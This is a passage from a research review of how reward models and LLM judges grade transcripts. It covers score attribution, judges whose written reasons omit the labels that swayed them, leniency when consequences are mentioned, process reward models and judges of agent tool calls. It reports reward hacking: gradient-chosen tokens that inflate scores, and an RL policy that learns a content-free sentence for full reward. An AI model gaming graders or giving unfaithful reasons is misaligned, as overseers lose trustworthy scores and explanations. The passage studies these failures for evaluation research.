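where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$. They fitted the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ to 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples. On new examples, the estimates were about as good as those from running many deletions each time, and they took less than half as long as running the model once.

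None of these models was acting as a grader, but the same procedure could be useful for long transcripts, where deleting every tool call in turn would take a lot of compute. A researcher could fit the coefficients to deletions on a sample of transcripts, use attention to find the parts that probably matter in the rest, and then check those parts by editing them. Without that calibration, attention weights can at best suggest which parts might matter.

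### Splitting the score into contributions

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that works backwards from the score. As a reward model processes text, each layer adds the output of an attention component and then of a feed-forward component to a running vector. The reward head, a single vector of weights $w_r$, turns the final vector $h$ into the score. Because $h$ is a sum, the score is one too. Leaving aside a final normalisation step,

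$$r = w_r^\top h + b_r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(w_r^\top \text{attn}_\ell + w_r^\top \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b_r$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the vector before the first layer, $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are the outputs of the two components in layer $\ell$, and $b_r$ is a constant. Each term is a component's contribution, or attribution.

Nadaf tested whether the components with the largest contributions also move the score most when their output changes. To measure the effect of a change, the library replaces one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, runs the rest of the model and records how far the score moves. Nadaf ranked all 64 components of two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, by contribution and by this effect, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when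 rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| ArmoRM | −0.28 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.03 |

Linear attribution did not predict causal importance in either model. On Skywork's helpfulness example, the last layer's feed-forward component had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward component moved the score by 30 points. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the values could easily change with more data. The library's decomposition of ArmoRM is approximate because the model combines 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt, while the library uses the average of their weight vectors by default.

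Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when one late component changes. This explanation fits the very last component poorly, because almost nothing comes after it. A simpler possibility is that the last component adds about the same amount to both responses' scores. Its contribution would then be large, but swapping its output between the two responses would change little. The first layer's huge effect is also less informative than it looks. Everything later depends on that layer, so replacing its output throughout the text is almost the same as replacing the text.

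Neither measurement says which part of a transcript mattered, because both concern parts of the model. Gradient methods do assign influence to the text. *Grad2Reward* (2026) calculates how the log-probability of a judge's verdict would respond to a tiny change in the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$, and multiplies this gradient by the vector itself:

$$b_t = \big(\nabla_{e_t} \log p(\text{verdict})\big)^\top e_t$$

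A gradient method can divide the reward among the tokens. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as deleting a tool call. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, a gradient method predicted the effects of deletion less well than calibrated attention did. Accuracy can also vary a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared a related gradient approximation with activation patching in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.95 in one model, but in the other, the approximation predicted its largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instruction, where the actual effect was negative.

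Attribution can still help people who want to repair a reward model's internals decide where to look first. In Nadaf's library, it takes about ten seconds per pair, while patching all 64 components takes about half an hour. Editing the tool calls is a simpler way to find out whether the score depended on them, and it requires only one more run of the model.

### A judge's written reasons

To test whether a judge's explanation leaves out something that changed the verdict, researchers add a label to each response, swap the labels and check whether the explanation mentions them.

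*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each pair falsely stated that one response was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Both judges also preferred responses labelled as human-written to those labelled as machine-written, by as much as 22 points for Gemini on the stories. In their written reasons, the judges never mentioned the labels and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

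A judge that relied on the date should have mentioned it in its explanation, even if it had a good reason to rely on it. For example, a judge might reasonably trust a recent factual answer more than one from 1950.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that some judges do mention the labels. It tested six judges with labels for date, source, education and the author's age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows some of the results. Positive shifts favour the 2025 label or, for ethnicity, the label "Black".

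| Judge | Label | Task | Shift in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

Swapping the dates shifted Qwen's verdicts by about the same amount on both tasks, but Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on one task and 5% on the other. It also often mentioned ethnicity, which had almost no overall effect on its choices. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label mattered. The shifts are net figures, so more verdicts may have changed than they suggest.

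These judges are now old, and the test put them at a disadvantage. The prompt asked for a brief reason, and the output format put the choice first, so the reason couldn't have helped produce the choice. Reasoning models, which think in writing before they answer, might do better.

### A sentence about consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The three judges rated 1,520 responses, most of which were answers to harmful requests that the judges rated as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One condition was neutral. In the second, the judge's instructions also said that low scores would lead to a model being retrained. In the third, they said that low scores would lead to it being withdrawn,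 and in the fourth, that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

All three judges became more lenient on average. On the two safety benchmarks, the share of responses they called unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the condition. The largest drop on these benchmarks was 9.8 points, with DeepSeek-R1 flagging 33.1% of subtly harmful responses in the neutral condition and 23.3% after the sentence about deployment. Across the 72 combinations of judge, condition, benchmark and type of response, the judge became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10.

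It is less clear that the consequences caused this. The sentence about deployment was expected to make judges stricter, but it made them about as lenient as the other two did. The researchers suggest that training has made the models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But the neutral condition had no added text, while each of the others had a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". A control paragraph about something harmless would show whether any such addition has the same effect.

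Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But finding no matches at all is surprising, because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should sometimes come up in reasoning about dangerous chemicals whether or not the judge has noticed the added sentence. The search may have missed text that it was supposed to cover. That would weaken the claim that the reasoning never acknowledged the framing, but wouldn't affect the finding that the verdicts changed.

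### What explanations are still good for

Explanations are more useful when a judge has to commit to evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges pairs of summaries with false authorship labels, then revealed the true labels. When the judges gave a verdict with a short explanation, they changed that verdict 76% to 85% of the time. When they first wrote notes with quotations and scored from those notes alone, they changed it 5% to 22% of the time. Part of this drop probably comes from ties. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of similar quality, and with the labels hidden, the judges called at least 82% of such pairs equal when they wrote notes first, but almost never did otherwise.

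Readers can also check the quotations and specific claims in a judge's explanation. If the judge writes that the refund agent confirmed eligibility, the tool calls show that this is false. If it writes that the eligibility check is missing, and doesn't say the same about the clean parent, then information from the tool calls must have reached it, because the final reply is identical in both transcripts. An explanation that discusses only the tone of the reply doesn't show whether that information reached the judge. Finding out whether the missing check affected the verdict still requires restoring the check and grading the transcript again.

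## Do graders of reasoning use the question and the steps, or mainly the final answer?

Most tests of how graders use reasoning come from mathematics, where a solution usually consists of a series of steps and a final answer that a program can check. Researchers can therefore remove or change the question, the steps or the answer and see whether a grader still prefers correct solutions.

### Removing parts of a maths solution

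*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested four open reward models on five maths benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench. Two are process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two are an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a process reward model's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution.

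For the main test, they sampled 32 solutions to each question from a small maths model and scored them with the smaller Skywork model. They then deleted part of the text, scored each solution again, and measured the change as $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ the new one. They tested four deletions: the question, the first half of the steps, the second half of the steps (which presumably included the answer), and all the steps, leaving only the box with the final answer.

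Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most. Deleting the second half of the steps often had a larger effect than deleting the first half. These scores don't depend on the final answer alone, because a grader that used only the answer would have given the bare answer box the same score as the full solution. Some of the change may come from how unusual the input looks with parts deleted.

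The researchers also either swapped the question for a different one or replaced its numbers with random ones. Both edits changed the scores more than deleting the question did. Replacing the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K.

The results show that these reward models use the question when there is one. A grader that ignored it would give a solution the same score whichever question came with it, but these models' scores changed a lot when the question was swapped. A good grader's scores should also change a lot, because a solution that was correct for the old question is usually wrong for the new one. The paper instead concludes that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. The results still leave open why the models do so well without the question.

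The study also measured how well the graders choose among several solutions. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and the Llama models chose from 8 solutions generated by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

| Grader | No selection | Full input | No question | No early steps | No late steps | Wrong question |
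|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

(For the 7B Skywork model, the paper prints 64.5 and 64.7 as the last two averages, but its own benchmark scores average 65.5 and 64.5.)

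Without the question, the smaller Skywork model loses 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection with the full input gains over no selection. This loss could be noise, because when the same grader chose from 8 solutions, it did better on MATH500 without the question (86.4) than with it (84.6).

The results with Llama are more informative because selection gains 8 to 10 points there. The two graders lose roughly a quarter of that gain when the question is removed, and they lose all of it and do slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong question. Best-of-N also tends to understate how much a grader uses the question, because all the candidates answer the same question.

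### Content that appears more than once

The graders likely do well without the question partly because solutions repeat much of it. In one GSM8K problem, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back 5 times a week, and the task is to find how far he walks. The solution starts by adding 3 miles there and 3 miles back, so a grader that sees only the solution can work out most of the question. If the question is changed so that Jeff works 8 miles away, the solution contradicts it. Restated content would therefore explain both why deleting the question has a small effect and why changing its numbers has a large one. The truncation study didn't test this, but a simple test would be to compare solutions that repeat the question's numbers with solutions that don't.

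Judges can fill in missing steps too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers deleted a required calculation from solutions, and judges still passed 78% to 99% of them. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, so passing a solution is defensible if the missing step is easy to infer. The researchers also added plausible but invented facts to solutions. A 26-billion-parameter judge flagged 29% of these solutions, compared with 5% of those with a deleted step.

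A judge that fills in a gap is harder to defend when the task is to write a complete proof. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model had to derive a conclusion from a list of rules. One step used the right facts but left out the rule that connects them to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The missing rule was in the problem statement, so the judges may have overlooked the gap because they had used the question.

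### From grading steps to grading answers

A process reward model is supposed to score each step on its merits. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team found signs that many such models mostly grade the answer. For four open models, including the 7B Skywork model, the lowest score was at the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. If the lowest score fell on a random step, it would be at the end of a ten-step solution only 10% of the time.

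Zhang and colleagues blame the way developers evaluate these models. Best-of-N selection counts only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. Suppose a policy writes two three-step solutions, and the grader multiplies its step scores to get a total (the scores are invented):

| Solution | Careful grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty second step, right answer | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 |
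| Sound until a slip in the last step, wrong answer | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

The benchmark marks the careful grader wrong for picking the second solution. The lenient grader misses the faulty step in the first solution, picks that solution, and is marked right. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring grader will tend to keep the lenient one.

In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model corrected its mistake or relied on recalled facts that happened to be right.

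The training labels may matter as much as the evaluation. Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate whether a step is correct by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. Zhang and colleagues used eight attempts and counted a step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. Under this rule, a wrong step is labeled correct if the model recovers from it even once. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes process reward models as measuring whether a step could lead to a correct answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

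The Qwen team compared a grader trained on 860,000 solutions with these automatic labels and one trained on 264,000 solutions with human labels. The grader trained on automatic labels was slightly better at best-of-8 selection, with 65.9% accuracy compared with 64.9%, but neither beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which got 66.2%. The grader trained on human labels was much better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step. Its average F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, was 56.5, compared with 40.1 for the other grader.

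The difference is largest when the answer is right and a step is wrong. ProcessBench has 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems. The 7B Skywork model found the error in 13% of them. The Qwen team built two graders from the same model. The one trained on an open set of automatic labels found the error in 1% of cases, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28%. The team's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found it in 56%. The team trained that grader only on solutions where the automatic labels and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was.

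The 40% figure is weaker evidence than these detection rates because a score at the final step can depend on all the reasoning before it. For example, a grader that estimates the chance of success might give the steps of a failing solution 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0.05. The lowest score is at the end, but every step contributed to it. This fits the truncation study, in which a Skywork model's score for the last step changed a lot when the researchers deleted the earlier ones.

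### Judges that are told to check the reasoning

Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge can be told explicitly to check the steps. CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability, counts a solution only if the final answer is right and a judge instructed in this way approves the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested three judges with essentially the measure's own prompt, which strongly emphasises the reasoning process. They edited 720 correct solutions in four ways. Each judge graded every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

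| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge, but changing the final answer cut acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. R1-distill, the small judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, still accepted most of the wrong answers.

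A changed number is a fairly mild error, though. The solutions were typically thousands of tokens long, and the researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps used the number. A judge might reasonably treat it as a slip, although judges were instructed to look for calculation errors. In concurrent work that Taşaltı and colleagues cite, frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had a right answer but invalid reasoning.

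In the last row of the table, the wrong answer appears throughout the solution, so more of the reasoning is wrong. Yet the two larger judges accepted these solutions more often than those where only the final answer was wrong. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these judges mostly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. This describes Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, which still rejected three quarters of the solutions in that row. V4-Flash may have solved the problems itself, or detected that the calculations no longer produced the stated result.

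A judge like this adds little to a plain check of the answer. With 64 attempts per question, requiring the judge's approval lowered older models' scores by 19.7 points on average. It lowered scores by only 4.1 points for newer models, whose correct answers the judge nearly always approved.

### *Reward Under Attack*: from small edits to training

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models under increasing pressure: the two Skywork models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the grader that did best on wrong steps above. Skywork's score for a solution is again the score of its last step, while Qwen's is the lowest score of any step.

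The first tests used edited versions of existing solutions. Some edits changed only the style, and others broke the link to the question or added a false assumption. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7B models.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
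| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes in style barely affected the models' rewards. Changing the numbers in the question affected rewards more than removing the question did, as in the truncation study. For swapped questions, the paper's averages conflict with its text, which reports that Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changed.

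Tiwari and colleagues interpret the results as a gap between fluency and logic, because many solutions with logical errors still received high rewards. There may be a simpler explanation for why false assumptions changed Skywork's scores only slightly. In the paper's example, the sentence "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" is added to a solution about remainders. If the later steps never use the assumption, the answer is still right, so a model that predicts success should lower its score very little, even though that score is too high as a check on the reasoning.

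Next, the researchers searched for text that would raise the reward of faulty solutions. They used the grader's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens and appended these to eight failed attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. The smaller Skywork model's average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its reward for eight attempts at AIME 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's reward reached only 0.35. For Qwen, whose tokens had to go before the solution, the reward fell. The attack was very effective against only one of the three graders, and was tested on very few problems.

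Finally, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, using only a grader's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork model as the grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen scores a response by its worst step, so a response that makes no mathematical claims contains nothing that would lower its score.

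To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.25 to 0.64, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.47. The wording therefore accounted for 0.17 of the 0.39 gain, or 43%. The researchers call the rest a content component, but it can hardly be better mathematics when accuracy is this low. It could come from features that survive rephrasing, such as a longer or more elaborate argument.

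The low accuracy is weaker evidence about the graders than it seems, because a policy this small can solve very few AIME problems under any reward, and the paper doesn't report what training on correct answers would have achieved. The rise in reward is better evidence, because the answers didn't improve to match. The rephrasing results also show the limits of tests on ordinary solutions. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 points, but training against the smaller model still produced wording that accounted for 0.17 points.

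### Reasoning that persuades judges of factual answers

A capable judge can often solve a maths problem itself, but it can't work out an obscure fact that way, so the reasoning in the transcript may have more influence on factual questions. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that produced the answer. The judges had no reference answer and had to reply, without reasoning first, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

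The researchers counted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and seven smaller open models as weak ones. The table shows false positive rates on Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions. Two models had written the answers. Qwen3-8B got 23% of them right, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46%. (The paper gives wrong acceptances as a share of all answers. Here they are a share of the wrong answers.)

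| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the strong ones. For example, Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers after reading it. But it also rejected more right answers, 44% compared with 9% before. Its verdicts were more accurate overall, partly because most of the answers were wrong.

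DeepSeek's reasoning misled all four judges, including DeepSeek itself. When the judges saw only the answers, they rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The reasoning must therefore have led them to accept answers they would otherwise have rejected, even if DeepSeek's mistakes were on harder questions that the judges were less able to answer.

The same effect can look like an improvement on an easy test, where most answers are right. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's share of correct verdicts as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were right, and with the reasoning it accepted 99% of all answers, right or wrong. On a set of harder maths problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its share of correct verdicts from 68% to 58%.

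Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, on topics such as the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning. At the start of the reasoning, these sentences lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% and Qwen3-8B's from 91% to 61%. At the end, they lowered the rates only to 39% and 86%. When the sentences were at the start, making one of them false lowered the rates by only another 2 to 5 points. The answer was the same throughout, so the judges were clearly using the reasoning, but they reacted more to the interruption than to the false statement.

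### Why the results differ

Whether a grader uses the steps depends a good deal on what it has to predict. The Skywork and Llama reward models estimate whether a solution is correct. The steps are evidence of that, so deleting them changes the score a lot. A faulty step that leads to the right answer affects the score much less, because the solution is still predicted to be correct. Qwen's process reward model is meant to detect faulty steps instead. It is better at finding them, but it can give full marks to a response with no answer.

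How much prompted judges use the steps probably depends largely on whether they can work out the answer themselves. A judge that can solve a maths problem may compare its own result with the final answer and make little use of the steps, while a judge that doesn't know a fact has to rely more on the reasoning it sees. The two judge studies also differ in that Taşaltı and colleagues let their judges think before giving a verdict, while Tu and colleagues didn't. Running the same judges on both tasks, with and without thinking first, would separate the effect of being able to work out the answer from the effect of thinking first.

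A judge can also reject an answer because it finds a faulty step, as a small judge did while thinking in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rewarding a judge there only for correct verdicts on answers also made it better at checking steps. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the judge o4-mini tended to catch faulty steps that contained concrete expressions, such as fractions and roots, and to accept those made up of procedural phrases, such as "let" and "substitute". Judges also seem to check familiar solutions more reliably. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models that could verify standard solutions to linear equations often failed on valid but unusual ones.

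These abilities help most when a bad step leads to a bad answer. If the answer is right despite a bad step, a judge that uses the steps only to assess the answer has no reason to penalize the step. The refund run without an eligibility check is an example, because the customer received the correct amount.

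## Do judges notice faults in an agent's tool calls?

Mohammadi built the support desk to test whether judges catch faults in an agent's steps, such as the skipped eligibility check. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct transcripts. A program then made 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. It changed one step in each and reran the altered calls, so the tool results still came from the simulated desk.

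The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. In one set-up, it received only the request and the reply and had to judge whether the reply resolved the request. In the other, it received every thought, call and result and had to check each step against the procedure. The table gives its recall, followed in brackets by its paired discrimination, which is recall minus the share of clean parents it flagged.

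| Fault | Reply changes? | Judge sees the reply only | Judge checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Policy requested for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Eligibility check skipped | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Wrong amount refunded | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
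| Invented promise added to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

On the first four faults, the reply-only judge couldn't tell the faulty run from its clean parent, and its recall varied only because it flagged some correct replies more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case to a human. The program could insert a skipped eligibility check or a changed amount only in cases that ended in a refund, and the judge often flagged those cases even when they were clean.

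Sorting the faults by severity would not have exposed the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not, which makes it look better at finding serious errors. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the clean parent transcripts reduces these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points, and the two faults that change the reply account for all of what remains.

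The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. However, 100 clean runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare in practice. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 59% of the judge's warnings would be correct.

### Asking about the reply or about each step

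The two set-ups differ in what the judge saw and what it had to do. Mohammadi compared all four combinations. The judge needed to see the steps to detect the first four faults, but telling it to report only faults it had reason to suspect from the reply still lowered its paired discrimination from +1.00 to +0.69.

Under the narrower instruction, the judge still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for the policy of an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. In 25 of the skipped checks, the reply gave the correct amount, so a judge that followed the instruction strictly would have passed them. The judge apparently reported unauthorised payments regardless of the instruction, but it usually reported pointless lookups only when it had to examine every step.

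### Invented promises, and a judge that flags everything

The sixth fault adds one of four invented sentences to a correct reply, promising a replacement, a cancelled subscription, a €10 voucher or a courier. The judge's instructions included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support, and unsupported claims were on its list of fault types, but the step-checking judge flagged only 9 of these 50 transcripts. It flagged all 8 transcripts with the voucher and 1 of the 42 with the other three promises.

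By a keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for the missed promises, and in 11 of them it named the invented statement and accepted it. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts didn't help, because in most of the missed cases none of the three flagged the transcript. The result rests on four sentences and one model, so the rate could be quite different with others. But it shows that a judge can check the calls very well and still be poor at checking the reply against them.

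A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same step-checking instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of its warnings that were right, was 0.85. A judge that flagged every transcript would score about the same, because three quarters of them were faulty.

The 8B model's verdicts were useless because it couldn't recognise when a run had no fault. It did get some information from the steps, though, since it named the step that the program had altered in 222 of the 297 faulty transcripts it flagged. Only one prompt was tested, so the failure on clean runs could be due to either the model's size or the prompt's wording.

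### Larger judges and medical orders

Ghafouri tested six judges, ranging from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on transcripts from medical-records agents. When the judges had to examine each step of the full transcript, their paired discrimination averaged +0.75 across eight kinds of fault. So the support-desk result isn't limited to one model or one set of tools.

The judges' detection rate varied widely with the kind of fault. On average, they flagged at least 93% of wrong patients, tenfold dose errors, swapped units and wrong medical codes. They also flagged 95% of orders placed without a required laboratory test. They did worse when the agent acted against a laboratory result (78%) or reported an order it had never placed (80%). They flagged only 49% of cases where the agent misstated a value from the record.

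As with the invented promises, some judges noticed the discrepancy but still gave a verdict of "safe". In nine of 40 such verdicts reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. Medical training didn't make a judge more reliable. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the general-purpose model of the same size, Gemma 3 27B, caught all nine.

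### Mistakes that agents make on their own

Real agents may rarely make the mistakes that researchers inject. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The checker can also detect skipped checks and wrong amounts, but it found none. It can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises.

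In these runs, seeing the steps gave the judge no clear advantage. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failures and 18 of the other 47 runs, a gap in flag rates of 46 percentage points. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the failures and 4 of the other runs, a gap of 38 points. The sample is tiny, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Still, the perfect score on four injected faults is weak evidence of how a judge will perform on an agent that typically fails in other ways.

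*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test on natural mistakes. It contains 1,000 transcripts from five models doing research, calling APIs and serving customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected that mistake. Two experts labelling independently agreed on 89.1% of steps.

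Twenty models then labelled the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of transcripts, it correctly identified the first wrong step or correctly found no error. Fan and colleagues found that both this model and the best open model tended to label too many steps as correct.

Most of the steps in this test are correct, and the benchmark's statistics imply that a model that labelled every step "correct" would score about 63% overall. It would score about 77% on the transcripts from BFCL, a benchmark of calls to programming interfaces, and only three of the 20 models did better than that. GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 64.9% on the BFCL transcripts, so it must have mislabelled more correct steps than it identified wrong or neutral ones. Judges of ordinary agent transcripts can therefore both miss real mistakes and object to reasonable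 steps.

### Scoring a list of planned calls

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested whether judges can assess a list of tool calls without seeing any results. Five models wrote the calls for made-up workplace requests. A program then compared each list with a reference on four points: the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls and whether they covered the request. Six judges, up to GPT-5.4, scored the same four points as 0, 0.5 or 1. If $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's, their agreement is

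$$\mu = 1 - |p - \ell|$$

On the hardest requests, when the judges had no reference, all six agreed with the program to a similar extent, with averages within about four points of one another for each model that wrote the calls. Verma and colleagues think agreement is limited mainly by the difficulty of the task, and that using a larger judge can't overcome this limit.

The way agreement is measured may also explain these results. The prompt for judges without a reference made full marks the default. A judge that always gives full marks has $\ell = 1$, so its agreement is $p$, the score of the model that wrote the calls. Six judges that give full marks most of the time will therefore get similar results, and their agreement will fall on hard requests because the agents make more mistakes there. Changing the default to half marks raised average agreement by at most one point for the three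 strongest agents, but by four to six points for the two weakest. The wording of the prompt was therefore at least part of the reason for the lower agreement on the weak agents' calls.

The program also checks which arguments a call contains but not their values, so it would give full marks to a refund of €800 instead of €80. A judge that marked down the error would agree less with the program's scores. The benchmark tests whether judges recognise a well-formed plan, which is only part of noticing a faulty call.

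### How often successful runs break the rules

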